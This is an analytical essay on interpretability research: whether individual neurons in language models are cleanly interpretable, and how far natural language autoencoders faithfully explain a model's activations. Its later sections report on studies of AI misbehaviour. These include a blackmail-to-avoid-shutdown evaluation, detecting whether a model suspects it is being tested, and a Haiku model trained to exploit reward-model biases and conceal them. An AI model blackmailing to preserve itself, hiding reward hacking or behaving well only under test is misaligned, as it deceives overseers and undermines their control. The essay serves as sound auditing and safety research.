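A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in GPT-2 rarely go far below zero, but those in Qwen multiply two numbers:

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

Here *g* and *u* are two weighted sums of the token's representation. The SiLU function leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so *g* works as a gate. When *g* is large and positive, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on *u*. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream if the activation is positive and subtracts it if the activation is negative.

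Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron, called poles, separately. A neuron that responds to contracts when positive and to recipes when negative would count as two clean poles, even though the neuron as a whole has two unrelated jobs. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then 81% of neurons have one main job on each side, and many of those still have two jobs in total. Counting poles is defensible because the two signs have opposite effects on the rest of the model, but people who quote the 90% as a share of neurons overstate the result.

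Cammarata offers the figure as a rough indication and qualifies it in a long footnote. It depends on the layer, how far down into weak activations one looks, and what one counts as "one thing". He removed the figure from a draft but restored it because early reviewers felt unanchored without it. In the small samples he examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

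The essay includes hedges, but it also makes much stronger claims. Its title presents cleanness as a fact, and its introduction says that "we can now understand most neurons" in models with up to trillions of parameters. A preliminary audit of one model, with a threshold that the auditor describes as adjustable, supports the hedged claims better than the stronger ones.

### Why things share a neuron

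Cammarata is more interested in why one neuron responds to several things than in the percentages. He argues that if superposition is the cause, the combination is arbitrary and a researcher can learn almost nothing from it. He proposes a different process, which he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one function and develops related ones, which can lead to others in turn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained network might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

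A chain of associations can connect almost any two ideas. For example, contracts lead to signatures, signatures to handwriting, and handwriting to Japanese calligraphy. An explanation that accepts such chains after the fact is easy to vary, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat as a sign that it is weak.

Two checks would make this explanation harder to vary. One is to watch the neuron during training, where recursive generalization predicts that "diy" should appear before "do it yourself". Cammarata says that he has watched neurons grow and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. The other is a blind comparison, in which raters would see pairs of jobs, some from one neuron and others from two different neurons, without knowing which were which. They should judge the pairs from one neuron to be much more closely related if Cammarata is right, and see little difference if the groupings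 are arbitrary.

### The cat, the car and the dog neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron always responded to a single feature, and researchers missed this because they described the images by the objects in them.

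"V shape" is a better label than "cats and cars" only if it correctly predicts the neuron's responses where "cats and cars" does not. If the neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to a V on a shirt or a road sign, and stop responding to a cat when someone edits the V out of the picture. Researchers used artificial images in a similar way to study curve detectors in the same network.

The second reinterpretation matters more for theory. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a car neuron in InceptionV1 connected to a set of dog neurons. They inferred that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, and the circuit became the original example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that the connections are real but that no later neuron uses that combination, as storage would require. He sees ordinary generalization and composition instead,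 and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for such storage.

The correction has limits. It is hard to prove that a signal is unused, since many later neurons might each use a little of it. Even without this one example, there is other evidence for superposition, such as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which store more features than they have dimensions.

Cammarata's experiments on new versions of InceptionV1 are stronger evidence because the two accounts predict different results. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. He also trained the improved network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of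 car, which split into neurons for particular cars in larger versions. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated things to share them, that sharing should have been most common in the small versions.

These networks classify pictures, and Cammarata himself judged how legible their neurons are. Other work on vision provides contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the older image network AlexNet. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components easier to interpret. Cammarata could answer that he expects messy neurons in old architectures. That reply fits his evidence, but it limits his claim to well-designed modern networks.

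### Why were the earlier figures so low?

In 2023, two well-known projects had come to nearly the opposite conclusion about language models. Cammarata gives both results for comparison.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | A small model with one layer | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole of a neuron |
| Standard | The project's most generous measure | A rater's score from 0 to 14 | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |
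| Result | About 1.7% interpretable | Median score of 0 | About 90% |

Anthropic's study was *Towards Monosemanticity*, which helped popularize sparse autoencoders. A score of 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. OpenAI's 1.7% is about 5,200 neurons, several times the number whose explanations scored at least 0.8.

The 1.7% and 90% figures in the table aren't directly comparable, because every row differs between them. Some of the difference surely comes from better tools. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote each explanation after seeing a few excerpts, while Goodfire now uses AI agents that can run experiments on a neuron. The tools still make mistakes. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it examined only earlier text.

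The models differ as well. The InceptionV1 experiments show that architecture alone can greatly affect how understandable neurons are, at least in image models. Size is a less convincing explanation, since OpenAI's scores fell in larger models. The scores may have fallen because larger models have messier neurons, or because their neurons are more specialised and GPT-4's short phrases described them badly.

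The remaining difference is in what counts as one job, which depends heavily on how researchers treat weak activations. The Titanic neuron activates most strongly on the Titanic and more weakly on other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Suppose its strongest activation is 10. A researcher who ignores everything below 5 might keep one token in 10,000 and find only the ship. Another who keeps the top 1% of tokens might include activations as low as 0.5 and find steam engines too. The first would report one job and the second several, from the same data. The invented legal-text neuron has the same ambiguity.

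Researchers also disagree about whether to define a neuron's job by the texts that activate it or by what it does next. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes the first approach. It treats many neurons in three open models as polysemantic because they activate on several patterns with distinct meanings. It splits each neuron's behaviour into parts and describes each part separately. These descriptions predict activations better than a single description written in one pass. This suggests that one phrase often leaves something out, even for neurons that Cammarata might count as having one main job with offshoots.

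*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a research programme at Anthropic, takes the second approach and studies what each neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it mixes hacking with scripture, but in both cases its output promotes the word "John". An existing automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Judging neurons by their output, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

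Whether the John neuron is "clean" depends on what a researcher wants from it. It is a good explanation of why the model wrote "John", but it doesn't help someone monitoring for hacking, because it is equally active in text about a Bible class.

Researchers could separate these causes by running the 2026 agents on GPT-2 XL and the 2023 method on Qwen3-32B, and scoring both with one fixed definition of a neuron's job. If the 2026 agents also find most GPT-2 XL neurons understandable, the difference between the models doesn't explain the change. If both methods do badly on GPT-2 XL and well on Qwen, architecture and training probably explain most of it.

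### The companion paper

On 10 November, Goodfire published more technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, with Cammarata as a co-author), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The paper described three ways neurons could have proved unworkable as units. Neurons might have had computational roles only in groups, their strong activations might have fallen on inputs that no short description covers, or descriptions might have been too vague to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires.

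They first tested how many neurons matter for each token. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If weak activations contribute little, researchers have a reason to focus on strong ones when deciding what a neuron does, whether or not strong ones are easier to label.

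How little is 2.9%? A comment written two years earlier about sparse autoencoders suggests caution. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that a small rise in loss can conceal a large drop in capability, and that researchers should convert it into the amount of training compute it wastes. The calculation runs as follows, with invented numbers:

- A model has a loss of 2.00, of which 1.70 comes from the unpredictability of text and no training could remove it. The removable part is 0.30.
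- A 2.9% rise adds 0.058, so the removable part grows to 0.358, or by 19%.
- If the removable part shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, the model now performs like one trained with a little under a third of the compute.

On these assumptions, the weak activations carry useful information. By the same measure, however, the alternative, sparse autoencoders, does worse. Bushnaq estimated that inserting a sparse autoencoder at one layer cut a model's effective compute to less than a tenth or even a hundredth of its original level. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, agreed with the point but said that finding the right curve for the conversion is hard.

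Tigges and colleagues then traced what individual neurons do. For a given firing, they identified the earlier neurons that drove it and the later ones that used its output, and grouped similar patterns into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Others had a few, and the team says some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. This goes further than labelling top examples because it includes the downstream effects that OpenAI's method left out.

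Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways. A judge model that read a description could tell whether a passage would activate the neuron, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text. A model could also use the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. When a neuron was removed, putting the simulated values into the network undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. New text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

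Even if the judge is right 95% of the time, most of its positive answers could be wrong for a neuron that seldom fires. Suppose one passage in 1,000 strongly activates a neuron, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that do and 95% of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly identify 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its positive answers would be correct. Comparing against random text can also hide that a label is too broad. If a neuron for Colorado were labeled "American states", the label would distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones, but not from passages about Utah.

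The other two tests are harder to pass by luck. Writing an input that activates the neuron more strongly than any earlier one requires a prediction about text that nobody had run through the model, and a wrong description would usually fail. But this test wouldn't reveal a second function, because the writer needs to find only one thing that activates the neuron. The simulation test comes closest to testing faithfulness because it checks whether the description can replace the neuron while the model runs. The simulation covers strong activations and leaves about a quarter of the repairable damage unrepaired.

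### Twenty-three other models

The sparsity result comes from one model, so an outside group tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is a small study, posted under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong on 28 November. It allowed loss to rise by 2.9%, as Goodfire had, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

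In all four families of dense models, which have no experts or router, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
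| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even the smaller share in large models is well above Goodfire's 7.8%, partly because Goodfire's figure leaves out the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This expert is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, it had to keep 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

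They also question how selective expert neurons are. In two mixture-of-experts models, a neuron's strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router had sent to its expert. When a standard clustering method grouped the tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the text beforehand. They haven't run this check on the model Goodfire used, whose router depends much less on a token's identity.

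The study's title overstates what its data show, much as Cammarata's does. A model can need many neurons even if each one is understandable. But the number of neurons affects how much work remains after labelling. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two years of full-time work to review the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for a single token. AI agents are faster, and labels can be reused, but someone still has to explain how those neurons worked together on that token.

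### What Hilton, Potts and Nanda objected to

The essay drew high praise, and one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. MIT Technology Review also collected objections from three researchers, which *Media Monitor* paraphrases. These objections all predate the companion paper.

Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. But Potts has also praised the field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a discussion paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, described the pace of technical innovation as "incredible" and noted that other people often dismiss the work. The companion paper partly answers the criticism that the essay is a hunch, because it replaces a preliminary audit with defined tests. The second criticism still applies,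 because researchers who can understand individual neurons must still work out how hundreds of thousands of them combine.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, just as a person might know 90% of the words in a physics paper and follow almost none of the argument. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles that have one main job, while Hilton's is a judgement about how much of a model's working anyone can account for, and there is no agreed unit for measuring that.

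Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. According to a headline in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he thinks the claim stretches "readable" too far. He could hold that view and still agree that many individual neurons are understandable.

Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that the finding had limits and was not a full solution, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He thus conceded most of Hilton and Nanda's objections, but not the one about the public's impression, which depends on what readers took from the title.

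Money is also at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This makes supporting results from outside Goodfire more valuable. They include Shone and Dunlap's findings and earlier work by the research group Transluce, which inneratom-ai credit with showing that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

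### From labelled neurons to an understood network

Neuron labels can be useful without a full understanding of the network. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. Starting with the model's own neurons saves a lot of work for a team investigating a particular problem.

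Accurate labels for single neurons don't establish that the whole network is understood, partly because small errors compound. Suppose a computation runs through 20 neurons and each label correctly predicts its neuron's behaviour 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and every neuron matters, all 20 labels will be right only 12% of the time. With 97% accuracy per label, the figure is 54%. A real network may tolerate some of these errors, but no one can tell how many from scores for individual neurons.

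Even correct labels may not show how a network computes its output. In the tiny XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues, each circuit had only a few neurons but hundreds of consistent interpretations. A researcher also needs to know what each neuron does with its inputs, which the modes in the companion paper begin to describe.

Neurons are also only part of the model, so a complete set of neuron labels wouldn't explain the attention heads. Even if every neuron were readable, that wouldn't remove superposition from the residual stream. In a model like GPT-2 Small, each layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses, superposition and neuron polysemanticity are distinct, and evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

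The unexplained remainder may matter more than its size suggests. In a model with a million neurons, 2% to 4% of the poles would be 40,000 to 80,000. An audit of ordinary text can't establish that nothing dangerous depends on them, or on the weak activations that the audit set aside. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that all of this depends on which texts researchers use. Interpretability was meant to anticipate surprising behaviour, so explanations should work on surprising text. The post's suggestions include patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, odd tokens known to cause glitches, system prompts and jailbreaks.

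An independent audit of the 90% figure could strengthen or weaken the case that most neurons are understandable, and inneratom-ai say they are preparing one. It would be most informative if it fixed the threshold for weak activations in advance, reported whole neurons as well as poles, and mixed in random directions without telling the raters. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people saw patterns in random directions of BERT as often as in its neurons. If that happened again, a high score would show little about neurons in particular.

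A more demanding experiment would extend Goodfire's simulation test from one neuron to whole layers, and eventually to every neuron, replacing their activations with values predicted from the written descriptions alone. If the model still performed nearly as well, the descriptions would capture most of what the neurons contribute, and Hilton's 0.01% would be hard to defend. If it performed much worse, researchers could restore the real activations one group at a time to see whether a few bad descriptions or many small errors were responsible.

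The last test is the one safety work needs. Researchers would use the neuron descriptions to predict what the model will do on the kinds of prompts testingthewaters lists, then compare those predictions with the guesses of someone who has read only the prompts.

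## What can be trusted when a model writes the explanation of its own activations?

A researcher who relies on descriptions of single neurons has to combine many of them for every token. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes a layer's whole activation at one token in a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced it in May 2026 and used it in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone can try it on two open models through the Neuronpedia website (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). But a language model writes the descriptions, so they can be plausible without being faithful.

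### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation, in the place where a word's representation would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads the description, without access to the activation, and outputs a list of numbers of the same length.
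3. Training adjusts both models so that the second list comes closer to the first.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

For example, if guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 and the NLA's loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

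The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

The loss does not require readable English. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE went up, because the two models had learned a code of their own. The researchers prevent this in two ways. Before the main training, they give both models a warm start on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, which alone brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. During the main training, they penalise the verbalizer for moving away from the word probabilities it had after the warm start. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

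The warm start also affects what the text is about. The researchers asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be thinking at the end of each passage. The verbalizer therefore learned to write about a model's expectations by training on Claude's guesses, which nobody had checked against a model's activations.

### How much of the text is true?

Readers can check a description's statements about the input against the input itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false statements were common and did not become rarer with training, though they were usually related to the input's subject. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred in the descriptions of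 neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

They also deleted statements one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false statements related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The results for single passages were noisy, so this test is at most a weak check on any one statement.

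Results for open models are worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for such models. Between 76% and 93% of the statements in their descriptions contradicted the input or had no support in it. For example, one input gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description from an NLA for Qwen gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

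Yet these descriptions were informative enough that another model that read only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can evidently get the singer's name wrong three times and still convey that the sentence is about to finish giving a real name.

Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs of their own and found that unsupported statements became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found that the rate stayed flat. The two groups used different models and judges, so it isn't clear which pattern is typical. Neither group found that better reconstruction made the text more truthful.

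The loss may be part of the reason. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly rules out north and south. The reconstructor must still choose one direction. If it guesses east, the squared distance is 0 when the answer is east and 4 when it is west, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess gives 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also averages 2, so the description doesn't reduce the average loss even though it halves the possibilities. Lek and colleagues changed the training so that this kind of partial information counts, and unsupported statements then grew more slowly.

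Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much reconstruction depends on details by replacing one specific statement at a time with a false alternative. In a released NLA for Qwen, reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 statements. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. A related control detected a topic known to be present only 28% of the time, but dividing the 2% by that rate would still give less than 8%. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score depended mostly on the gist.

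Dingeto also built small artificial cases in which the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to use false wording as a private code. That wording had little effect on a separately trained reconstructor.

Anthropic's researchers had looked for codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and found only small drops in FVE. This is good evidence against a code hidden in word choice or order, but weaker evidence against the kind Dingeto found, because a careful paraphrase of a false statement keeps the same false claim. Using a separately trained reconstructor would be a better test.

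Developers can also reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase of training in which a judge model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. Accuracy rose substantially. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged instead. But the judge could check statements only against the input text and its likely continuations, and it was instructed to ignore statements about the model's inner state, the ones researchers most want to rely on.

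### Identifying a state and explaining it

Even an NLA that makes no mistakes about its input faces a deeper objection. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, October 2026) argues that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not the description is correct about what the activation does.

A description might have two parts: the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. Swapping Texas for California in Claude's activations was a different kind of test, because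 a wrong account of the Texas features would have predicted the wrong answer.

The experiment with deleted statements doesn't answer this objection, since every deleted statement was about the input. The editing experiments come closer to answering it. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation at the line break. Claude then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

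This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model in the way the words suggest. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because adding a strong "mouse" direction might make Claude write "mouse" even if it had no plan to write "rabbit". When the researchers replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding a difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently did when they made the replacement at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

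In a second experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered with the difference. Odd answers became much more common than after steering with a random direction. Here the edit didn't name the output it was meant to produce, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. (The setup is delicate. The researchers could not reproduce Claude's original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.)

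Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the choice, but they argue that the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, since each would respond to the edit in the same way. This is a fair objection to the researchers' word "belief", but a weaker one to the more modest claim that information about the reward influenced the answer.

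A useful control would be to make the same edit to descriptions of tokens unrelated to rewards. If the resulting direction worked equally well, the success would come from the words the researchers inserted and would not support the NLA's description of the original token.

### Does the model suspect a test?

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a safety test. In one such test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which Claude could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning any suspicion that it was being tested, but the NLA's text described a constructed scenario meant to manipulate the model. Asking Claude whether it thought this was a test may not reveal what it thought at the time, because it might work that out only when asked, or answer dishonestly.

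There is no record of the model's belief to compare with the NLA's text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken Claude's suspicion that it was being tested. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of Claude's response and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test.

- **Tests against real use.** The share of suspicious transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never voiced suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions the share was 4%, or two transcripts out of 50.
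- **Steering.** The researchers added or subtracted a direction computed from a prompt that told Claude it was undergoing testing. The measure rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried.
- **Realism.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were within noise.

These results make it very likely that the NLA detects something connected with testing. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The two suspicious coding sessions illustrate the problem. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so Claude was presumably representing evaluation as a topic, without necessarily believing that it was being evaluated. The steering result is harder to attribute to formatting because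 the prompts stayed the same, but it too could reflect the concept of testing without the belief.

Prompts that look misleading would be more informative, such as exam questions pasted in by a real student or a safety test disguised as a dull office task. If the measure tracked Claude's belief about whether it was being tested, it would depend on whether Claude had recognized the disguised test, not on how much the prompt resembled an exam.

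The researchers treat the measure as relative and uncalibrated. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time, and the 50-token rule is arbitrary. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, checking 10 tokens would falsely flag about 10% of transcripts, and checking 50 would falsely flag about 39%. The measure can also undercount suspicion. On the blackmail test, it detected suspicion less often than Claude openly expressed it. Developers can use it to compare two versions of a test, but not to measure how suspicious a model is.

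### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model whose secret they knew. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of the reward models used in training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly.

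Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data, by noticing that its descriptions linked the odd behaviour to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The NLA's advantage disappeared when agents could search just the data that contained the invented documents, because a search for "reward model" found them almost immediately.

This is the strongest evidence that NLAs can uncover something important, because the answer was known and the NLA's training data didn't contain it. It is less clear whether the information came from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had the Oxford study in its weights and might have supplied the connection itself. The activations did matter to some extent, since an NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. A stricter control would give activations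 from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 to the same verbalizer. An auditor might not care where the information came from, but it matters to anyone who treats the text as a report of what the model was representing at that token.

### Does a description reveal more than the input?

Earlier methods raised the same doubt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested verbalizers that use activations to answer questions such as which currency a country uses. The best one averaged 64% accuracy with Llama and 61% with Ministral. The same models scored 64% and 68% when they read the question and the text without the activations.

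Li and colleagues then made up people and gave them favourite foods, sports and so on. When they taught these facts only to the model under study, the verbalizers they tested got none of the answers right. When they taught the facts only to the verbalizer, one verbalizer gave the made-up answer to 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the topic. Each topic had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses account for some of these matches, but the verbalizer was also drawing on its own knowledge. An NLA's verbalizer starts with the same knowledge as the model it describes, which avoids the mismatch but makes it harder to tell which model's knowledge appears in the text.

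Other results are mixed. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer any question about an activation. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an informal post, reports that one oracle was better at guessing neighbouring tokens in a model's written reasoning than a language model given the same text. The oracle's F1 score was 0.38 against 0.30 for the next token, and 0.45 against 0.20 for the previous one. But it did little better than chance at predicting which of two answers the model was about to give. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, asked whether NLAs for open models reveal the steps a model takes when it solves a maths problem without writing out its working, and concluded "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

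Bazzani and Mossing have the best evidence on the other side. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essayist's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the questions, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions than with the text itself. The descriptions therefore provided information that Qwen could not report when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate with the text than Qwen was with either the text or the descriptions. The text therefore contained the information, but Qwen had failed to extract it. An NLA might be most useful when the model under study is the strongest available, because no better model could then be used to read the text.

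Explaining behaviour is harder than describing an author. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from ordinary use and found their causes by editing the prompts. For example, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave AI agents the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder.

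None of the tools helped. Across the settings tested with Gemma, they changed AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004. The agents used the tools, but misleading hints offset the useful ones. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. This adds a different kind of support for Šekrst and Geld's argument, because training that rewards identifying an activation produced text that seldom offered a causal explanation.

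Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with models like the altered Haiku, where training has planted a secret. There, the descriptions contain something plainly out of place, such as a reference to reward models in a conversation about omelettes. The cause of everyday behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which part matters. Their test covers only causes that a change to the prompt can reveal, so NLAs might still do better on other causes.

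### Checking by other methods

Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes in NLA descriptions, use them to form hypotheses, and then test those hypotheses in other ways. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training data, searched for it and found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer itself. A separate method that traces influence between features gave the same result.

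Such checks support the conclusions better than the descriptions could alone, but it is less certain that the NLA was needed to reach them. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from the NLA research to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes. In each case, the reported cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who described the behaviours knew the causes and may have hinted at them, but the result suggests that many of these hypotheses were available without looking inside the model. NLAs may be more valuable for scanning many transcripts for things nobody has thought to ask about.

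Šekrst and Geld point out that independent checks are easiest to find for ordinary behaviour, where a wrong explanation does the least harm. They suggest a partial remedy that uses the NLA's own parts. A researcher would edit the sentence about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score gives that sentence no support. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as expected from the sentence. A model in ordinary use has no planted Oxford study to compare with the text, so testing a claim about a hidden objective would require a prediction about the model's behaviour.

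## What evidence should be required before an interpretation counts as established?

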